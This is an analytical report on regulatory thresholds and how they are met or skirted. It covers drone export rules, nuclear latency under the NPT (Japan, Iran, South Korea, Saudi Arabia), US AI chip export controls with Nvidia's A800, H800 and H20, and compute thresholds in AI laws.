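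In 2026 the Commerce Department also loosened controls on civilian drones. A January rule made it easier to export to allies and partners some drones that could fly 300 kilometres with lighter payloads, Barker reports in *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*. An August rule raised the flight-time threshold for national security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). The same rule tightened controls on exports to some countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes (CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026)).

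China revised its drone controls that autumn. Since 18 November, exporters have needed licences for autopilots and engines specially designed for drones, some related technology, and drones with specified characteristics, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry cited China's non-proliferation obligations and promised to approve applications that met the requirements. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it because they worried that Chinese firms were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea.

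## Nuclear capability short of a bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the missile regime, which limits what suppliers will sell, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits what countries may build for themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in 1968, and it now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations. It recognizes five nuclear powers and sets a limit of zero nuclear weapons for every other member. A country can stay at zero and still legally acquire most of the plants, materials and skills it would need to build a bomb.

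Specialists call this capability *nuclear latency*. A government that deliberately keeps the option of moving quickly to a weapon is *hedging*. Latency can be a by-product of an ordinary nuclear power industry, so a country may have latency without hedging.

### What the treaty bans and what it protects

The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* summarizes Article II as forbidding members without nuclear weapons to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. The treaty does not define where manufacture begins. In 1968 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that building a prototype would violate the article, as would making parts that had no use except in a bomb. Under his interpretation, a country could still do nearly everything short of building the weapon, since enriching uranium or stockpiling bomb-usable material for a peaceful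 programme would be allowed if inspectors had access.

Under the standard agreements, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the nuclear material a country has declared and check that none has gone missing. They have much less power to look for hidden material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* explains that secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed this gap, and that negotiators finished a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

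Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published online by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), protects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not mention enrichment. Iran and many developing countries argue that a right to nuclear energy includes the right to make the fuel. American officials have denied this. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that the article did not mention a right to enrich. American officials can also point out that the right applies only to conduct that conforms with Article II, so a country that has hidden nuclear work may have lost its claim to it.

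The two sides in the dispute over a "right" to enrich uranium disagree less than they seem to. The treaty does not ban enrichment, so a member that accepts inspections may enrich whether or not it has a right to. The distinction matters when other governments want to stop a member from enriching. If enrichment is a right, they should not punish a country for it and perhaps should help, since Article IV also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear equipment. If the treaty merely does not forbid enrichment, suppliers can refuse to sell the technology and can require their customers to give up enrichment.

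Article IV was one of the concessions made to secure the treaty. Industrial countries such as West Germany, Japan and Italy feared that the ban on weapons would leave civilian nuclear technology to the countries that already had the bomb. The concession resembles the compensation that Kennedy offered his generals in 1963, but it was meant to win over foreign governments.

### How far reactor fuel is from weapons-grade uranium

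Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, ordinary reactor fuel is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium is over 90 per cent. SIPRI treats 20 per cent as the lowest concentration practicable for a weapon.

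Enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of what must be removed to reach weapons grade is already gone by the time the material is suitable for a reactor, even though reactor fuel is close to the bottom of a scale from 0 to 90 percent uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms left for each uranium-235 atom | Share of the original uranium-238 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 142 | – |
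| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24 | 83% |
| 20% | 4 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 99.5% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.1 | 99.9% |

*Calculated from the concentrations alone, on the simplifying assumption that no uranium-235 is lost.*

Engineers measure the effort in a different unit, which accounts for the uranium-235 lost and the growing difficulty of separation. Published estimates in that unit are somewhat lower, at roughly 70 per cent of the work towards weapons grade for reactor fuel and roughly 90 per cent for uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

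The NPT sets no maximum for enrichment, so a member that has declared its material and admits inspectors can enrich uranium to 20 or 60 per cent without exceeding a numerical limit in the treaty. However, a high level with no obvious civilian use is evidence about the purpose of the enrichment.

The other route to a bomb is plutonium. It forms in reactor fuel during normal operation, and *reprocessing* plants separate it from the spent fuel. These plants also have a civilian use, because some reactors can use the plutonium as fuel. A country taking either route would still have to turn the material into a working weapon and find a way to deliver it, so having the material does not make it a nuclear power.

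### Japan's plutonium

Japan has more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. It owned about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, some 36 of them stored in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms per weapon, the 8 or 9 tonnes inside Japan would be enough for more than a thousand bombs. Inspectors monitor all of it, and Japan has accepted the Additional Protocol.

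Most of Japan's plutonium stock is left over from a failed energy plan. Japan has little fuel of its own, and its planners expected a new kind of reactor to run on plutonium and produce more of it. The prototype, Monju, leaked coolant in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government decided to scrap it in 2016. Japan also meant to burn plutonium in its ordinary reactors, but most of those shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission set another ceiling at the existing level, promising not to let the stock exceed about 47 tonnes. The stock has since fallen slightly.

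Some evidence also suggests that Japan was hedging. In 1969, a few months before Japan signed the NPT, an internal planning paper in the foreign ministry recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being, but keep the economic and technical potential to make them and not let other countries interfere with it. The paper was not a cabinet decision, and the energy plan alone would explain the reprocessing. But the paper shows that some officials wanted the option to make nuclear weapons before the treaty bound Japan, and saw no conflict between keeping that option and joining the treaty.

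In the following half-century Japan did not use the option. The American promise to defend it is probably a large part of the reason.

### Iran and the limits of 2015

Iran joined the treaty at the start, but in 2002 an opposition group revealed that the country was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had run an organized weapons programme until 2003. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but it refused, citing Article IV.

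In July 2015 Iran accepted much tighter limits than the NPT's in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 before the deal. For ten years it could operate just over 5,000 of its older centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, compared with about 19,000 then installed. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

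Most of the ceilings in the preceding cases were near or above what the parties already had, but the 2015 limits required Iran to give up almost all its enriched uranium, and the IAEA reported that it did. The agreement also allowed Iran to enrich with international approval, which the Security Council had refused for nine years. Opponents in the United States and Israel said this legitimized the programme. They also objected that the limits expired, after which Iran could build a large enrichment industry without violating any agreement. They were right about the text on both points, but the alternative of allowing no enrichment had worked poorly, since Iran had multiplied its centrifuges while the Security Council's limit was zero.

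President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran observed the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. It exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment in July 2019, then began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025. That would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

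This growth came after the ceiling collapsed, which is reasonably good evidence that the ceiling had restrained it. Sanctions and sabotage gave Iran other reasons to expand, so the end of the limits does not explain the whole increase. The NPT remained in force throughout and did not stop the increase. No power reactor needs uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Iran probably produced it to gain bargaining power, to shorten the path to a weapon, or both.

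Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

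The strikes also ended most inspections. In November 2026 the IAEA told its board that its staff had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The agency believes Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Before the war, inspectors had at least known how much uranium Iran had and where it was.

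A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it. American officials who read out the draft said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Negotiators failed to agree on the details by the 17 August deadline. Iran has refused to send the uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. In early December Iran's foreign minister said his country was still willing to talk if it thought the Americans were sincere (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

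The dispute also spoiled the NPT's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Article II already binds Iran to that. Iran would not accept being singled out, and it objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on facilities that had been under inspection. The conference president gave up on an agreed document, making this the third review conference in a row to end without one. He called the result "disastrous for this regime". The next conference is in 2031.

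### South Korea and Saudi Arabia ask for enrichment

The United States long tried to limit nuclear latency through its own cooperation agreements, which countries must sign to get American nuclear technology. It often used these agreements to keep customers from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The strictest version, the "gold standard", requires a country to renounce both.

South Korea agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing in 1972. Its 2015 agreement with the United States created a joint commission that could approve enrichment up to 20 per cent, but the United States kept refusing its requests. In November 2025, the White House announced support for a process leading to both activities (Davenport, 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). South Korea wants to supply fuel for the reactors it exports and to reduce its nuclear waste. It also has missiles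 that could carry nuclear weapons and an active public debate about whether to build them. North Korea accused the United States of helping South Korea become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

Kim writes in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* that talks resumed in June 2026. By July, the South Korean news agency Newspim was reporting that they were moving much more slowly than expected.

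Saudi Arabia signed its own agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) points out that the agreement opens a path to enrichment up to 20 per cent and does not require the Additional Protocol, although Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. American inspectors would check only the sites where the two countries cooperate. Enrichment would depend on a two-year study of whether it makes commercial sense. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, predicted that the agreement would take effect in December. Trump has said that he will not carry it out unless Saudi Arabia recognizes Israel, a condition that is not in the text.

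The 20 per cent figure in both agreements is at least four times the enrichment that most power reactors use. By the estimates above, enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Some newer civilian reactor designs use fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent. South Korea also wants such fuel for submarines, but its current agreement prohibits military use.

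In these requests, countries claim rights because other countries have them. South Korea wants the rights that Japan has, according to Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S*. Four days after the Saudi signing, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited the deal as a further reason to upgrade "Korea's nuclear rights". The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, but its agreement promises terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East, so it can ask to reopen the question. Ford's negotiators reasoned in much the same way about equal ceilings at Vladivostok, where a lower number seemed insulting regardless of its military value.

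Fear of running short of fuel is a more ordinary motive. RSIS (2026), a commentary from Singapore's Rajaratnam School of International Studies, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that an American ban on Russian uranium takes full effect in 2028. Some governments are therefore considering their own enrichment plants. The commentary argues, correctly, that latency need not mean proliferation, but a plant built to secure fuel gives a country the same capability as one built as a hedge.

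### Counting latent states

Politicians and campaigners have often exaggerated how many countries could quickly build a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticizes a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build one within months. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, worried about what he called "virtual nuclear weapons States", but a country needs more than a reactor to be one.

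*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists every known enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012, 253 entries in all, and counts a country as latent if it had at least one. Thirty-one countries had been latent at some time, and ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a paper on how the United States treats latent states, compares the 31 with the 13 countries that have ever had the bomb. Those 13 apparently include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.

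This broad test puts a small laboratory plant in the same category as an industry that could produce material for many bombs a year. All 31 countries therefore have a starting point, but the count is little guide to how quickly each could build a bomb.

A count of plants does not reveal intentions, so other researchers have tried to define hedging. Ariel Levite described it in the early 2000s as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the ability to build weapons within weeks to a few years. Vipin Narang later distinguished governments that merely have the technology, those that would build a bomb if an ally abandoned them, and those that stop just short of a weapon because their leaders have not agreed to go further. Japan belongs in the second group, while Iran after 2003 fits better in the third.

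Researchers disagree about whether latency protects a country. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes three ways it might. A latent state can threaten to build a bomb if others provoke it, it might build one in time to retaliate for an attack, or its enemies might suspect that it already has one. He calls this a path to security "rife with obstacles". He and Tkach earlier found that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes.

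Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design and found that latency had no significant effect on whether a country became a target, and that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and predicted that it would do Iran more harm than good. With only 31 countries to study, modest changes in method can reverse such a result.

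*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) examines countries that tried to win concessions from the great powers by threatening to build a bomb. Some succeeded, but many others failed. Volpe argues that the threat works best when a country has enough technology to be believed, but not so much that nobody trusts it to stop.

The bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026 fits Mehta and Whitlark's prediction, and Volpe would probably place Iran beyond the middle range. Fuhrmann argued in 2025 that countries could gain some benefits of nuclear deterrence without building weapons, and he revisited that claim in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). One war cannot settle whether latent deterrence works, partly because other latent states, such as Japan, have never faced anything similar. Iran's rivals also had reasons to attack it that had little to do with enrichment.

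### What the treaty did to latency

The NPT did not stop the spread of latency and was never meant to. It is doubtful that the treaty caused that spread. Canada was separating plutonium by the early 1950s, India had a reprocessing plant by the mid-1960s, and a shared European plant opened in Belgium in 1966. President Eisenhower had been offering nuclear technology to other countries since 1953. Before any of them joined the treaty, governments wanted nuclear power for their own reasons, and Japan's officials also wanted the option of building weapons.

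Article IV may still have contributed slightly to the spread of nuclear capability. It obliged members to share technology, and accepting inspections made a country a more acceptable customer. But suppliers have restricted enrichment and reprocessing equipment since the 1970s, so the obligation had the least effect on access to the plants most useful for making a bomb. Iran, for example, got its first centrifuges from a Pakistani smuggling network.

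The case that the treaty made latency respectable is much stronger. Iran cited Article IV when it defied the Security Council, and Foster's reading meant that a government could describe almost any declared plant as peaceful and lawful. Countries would mostly have made these arguments in some form anyway, since without the treaty no rule would have forbidden enrichment. The treaty supplied the language of rights, and it supplied inspectors whose approval a government could cite. That approval has some value, because inspectors could assure Japan's neighbours that its plutonium was where Japan said it was, and they can no longer give Iran's neighbours a similar assurance.

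Ten of the 31 latent states, nearly a third, built nuclear weapons. Defenders of the treaty reply that this is few, but the timing is stronger evidence for their case. Six of the ten had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature or at about that time. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs while outside it, and South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons. Only North Korea joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before its first test.

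This record partly reflects which countries signed. Countries determined to have weapons could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, and Downs and colleagues would not credit the treaty with the restraint of members that never wanted a bomb. But Iraq, Libya and Iran all ran secret weapons programmes after joining. They relied heavily on hidden facilities, which suggests that legally building up declared plants was less useful to them than critics of Article IV assume, at least while inspectors were watching.

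In some countries latency probably displaced a weapon, and it was far less dangerous than the weapon the treaty banned. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. His forecast deserves the same suspicion as the projections of Soviet forces that Ford relied on, but a better one is hard to make. Jeff Kaplow, a political scientist, fitted statistical models of proliferation to successive periods and tested each on other years. He found that the causes had shifted over time, so the pattern of the 1950s is a poor guide to what would have happened after 1970 without a treaty.

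A treaty that banned enrichment and reprocessing along with weapons would probably have had far fewer members. When the United States offered nuclear cooperation to Middle Eastern countries on the condition that they give up both technologies, the United Arab Emirates accepted. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, reports that Jordan resisted, and that Egypt and Türkiye balked at a permanent ban and turned to Russia for their reactors.

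## AI chips and training runs near regulatory thresholds

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models, defined by two numerical thresholds. Nvidia, the American company that designed most of those chips, soon began selling Chinese customers a version that fell below one of them. Lawmakers in Europe and some American states have since imposed duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Companies' responses to the chip rule are much easier to see, because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, while AI developers seldom disclose how much computation they use.

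### Two measures for one chip

Companies train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to calculate and exchange results quickly, or they spend much of their time waiting for one another's results. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, set one threshold for calculation speed and another for the speed of exchanging data.

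An exporter calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800). The other threshold was a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting the chip's working memory.

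A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could keep a chip's full speed if it slowed the links. It could not do this with easily reversible software, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher bandwidth. The agency presumed that it would refuse most licence applications, as the members of the missile regime do for large missiles. Chinese companies could still buy any number of chips below either threshold.

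Nvidia's A100 had a bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The company made the A800 for China, reducing the bandwidth to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving the rest of the chip the same, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Nvidia then adapted its newer H100 in a similar way and called it the H800. A spokesperson described the A800 as "another alternative product" for Chinese customers, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*.

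There is little doubt that Nvidia designed the A800 to meet the export rule, since it sold both the original chip and this reduced version, and the two differed in the property that the rule measured. By contrast, it is often unclear whether anyone reduced the range of the 280-kilometre missiles to meet their export limit.

### What DeepSeek trained on the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. The company reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on all the chips. V3 matched leading American models of the time on many tests. The next month DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering.

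DeepSeek's engineers had arranged the training so that the chips sent less data over the slowed links. The bandwidth limit made their work harder but left them the full calculating speed of the H100. The rule did not help DeepSeek, because without it the company could have bought H100s. If the rule had covered processing performance alone, DeepSeek could not legally have bought even the H800s.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

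In October 2023, before DeepSeek trained V3, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some unrestricted chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped bandwidth from the test, so any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

The agency also expected customers to buy larger numbers of weaker chips. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a performance as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that density distinguishes modern, efficient chips from older ones that the government did not want to control. Exporters could not avoid the rule by putting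 several small chips on one circuit board, because they had to add up the chips' performance.

A second tier covered chips just below these thresholds. Exporters could send them to China if they notified the Bureau of Industry and Security 25 days ahead and it did not object. A summary by the bureau described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

Nvidia then designed the H20. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that the company was "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density with its new chips for China. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the H20 has a processing performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. At that density, the notification tier began at a performance of 2,400, so the H20 fell below even that threshold by little more than 1 per cent.

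| Chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

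*Performance figures are rounded and calculated from Nvidia's specifications by the method in the export rules.*

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, a much bigger cut than the H800's slower links. But the 2023 rule no longer limited link bandwidth, so Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip must reread much of the model for each word or word fragment it produces. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, and reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computation when they run.

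Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told investors that the company had reconfigured its products to be "not software hackable in any way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Nvidia had made real reductions that customers could not undo, unlike a missile maker that only advertises a shorter range.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, objected to the idea that companies were entitled to sell any chip below the threshold. In December 2023 she warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day". Nvidia nevertheless sold the H20 in China for about a year before the government restricted it.

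### Licences, tariffs and remote access

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20. This time the requirement applied to a named product, but it also covered any chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The agency had dropped bandwidth from its test 18 months earlier and was now using it again. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the change, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

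The restriction lasted about three months. In July, as part of a truce in the trade war with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, according to Fortune (2025). After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026, the government began reviewing H200 applications individually.

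The new policy covered chips with a processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. The H200 had almost seven times the processing performance of the H20, which the government had blocked the previous April. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the decision to the summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and no new assessment of the chips' capabilities explains it. The article also notes that the arrangement imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

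China itself then limited the trade. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

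By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, though she did not explain why.

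Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. CSET had pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected the government to address it within a year, but it took three. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on remote access to stop companies from getting around the rules through data centres abroad (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

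The new rule set another threshold, described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a total processing performance above 12,000,000. That is about 760 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among sites that are linked to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them.

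The export rules clearly caused Nvidia to make the A800, H800 and H20. The rules probably did not increase China's computing power, because without them Nvidia's customers there would have bought the A100 and H100. But the first rule was weak because it gave Chinese companies another year to buy chips that were almost as good for training, and they could keep using those chips after the 2023 rule stopped the sales.

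The controls also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. SemiAnalysis reported that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which it ranked between the A100 and the H100. By August 2026, James thought the H200 had arrived too late to win back the market from Chinese manufacturers. Karako makes a similar complaint about export limits on drones. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of its growth.

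### Thresholds that trigger duties

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

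California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Both mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

None of these laws prohibits training a model above the threshold. They resemble the notification tier for chips more than the licence requirement, and a company willing to do the paperwork can use as much computation as it can afford. The proposed international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would go further and ban training above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

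### Do models cluster below the lines?

A developer that wanted to avoid the European duties could end its training run just short of 10^25 FLOP. If many did this, a chart of models by training compute would show a cluster just below the line and a gap just above it. This pattern would be stronger evidence of avoidance if it appeared only after the EU had chosen the number. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most models, and an error of a factor of two could easily put a model on the wrong side of the line.

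*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models had passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that the research group Epoch AI had found. The paper's middle forecast is 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For the 10^26 FLOP threshold, it forecasts 24 models and 81 models by the same dates.

These forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training spending and do not test whether the law changed anyone's behaviour. The 24 models show that developers were willing to cross the threshold, but they finished the models before the European duties took effect in August 2025. A few companies may have stayed below the threshold while most exceeded it.

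DeepSeek's V3 was below the European line, and nothing suggests that it was there because of the law. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses to process a given word or word fragment) and each *token*, or fragment of text, in the training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

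6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold at the same rate, DeepSeek would have needed to run its 2,048 chips for about 170 days instead of 57. The limited number of chips and the cost of running them are enough to explain why V3 stayed below it. The same is probably true of many smaller models, since most developers cannot afford to train a model near the threshold.

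### More ability from the same training compute

Regulators count training compute for much the same reason that SALT negotiators counted launchers. Both are easier to measure than the danger itself. Developers can estimate compute before training, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, optimization and model designs can increase a model's abilities without more compute. It therefore recommends using compute mainly as a first filter for models that need closer examination.

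As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what had required 10^25 a little over two years earlier. The plausible range for the halving time is roughly five to 14 months, but even the slowest rate would produce the same tenfold saving in about four years.

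Another method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the answers of its larger model R1, and the smaller model solved 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47 per cent. Distillation gave the smaller model some of R1's ability without DeepSeek having to repeat R1's training.

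The AI Act covers part of this. Its preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune a model, so a developer has to include the compute used to produce the larger model's answers. It does not mention the compute used to train the larger model, which is usually far greater.

A developer can also have a finished model use more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or by generating several answers and choosing the best. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, so V3 would use about 37 trillion operations to write 500 tokens and 20 times as many to write 10,000. This extra computation can greatly improve answers to hard questions, but it doesn't count as training.

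*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that such techniques could let developers avoid the duties attached to the thresholds. It quotes other scholars who complain that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds". The paper shows that the law's wording allows this, but not that any company has done it on purpose. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use better algorithms and smaller models, which reduce training and running costs. They would almost certainly have adopted them without any threshold, so most of this progress is not displacement.

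A company that trains with 10^26 FLOP can use the same algorithms as a developer below the threshold and let its model reason for just as long, so the most capable models will probably remain above the threshold. A compute threshold can therefore still work well for monitoring the leading developers, but it works much less well for catching every model with a particular dangerous capability, because developers will need less compute each year to build one.

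### How regulators can adjust

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators as algorithms or hardware improve. It can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

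California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions in the state's AI law every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's legislators tried to deal with distillation in advance by passing a bill in June 2025 that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would probably have missed small models like DeepSeek's, which are cheap to distil.

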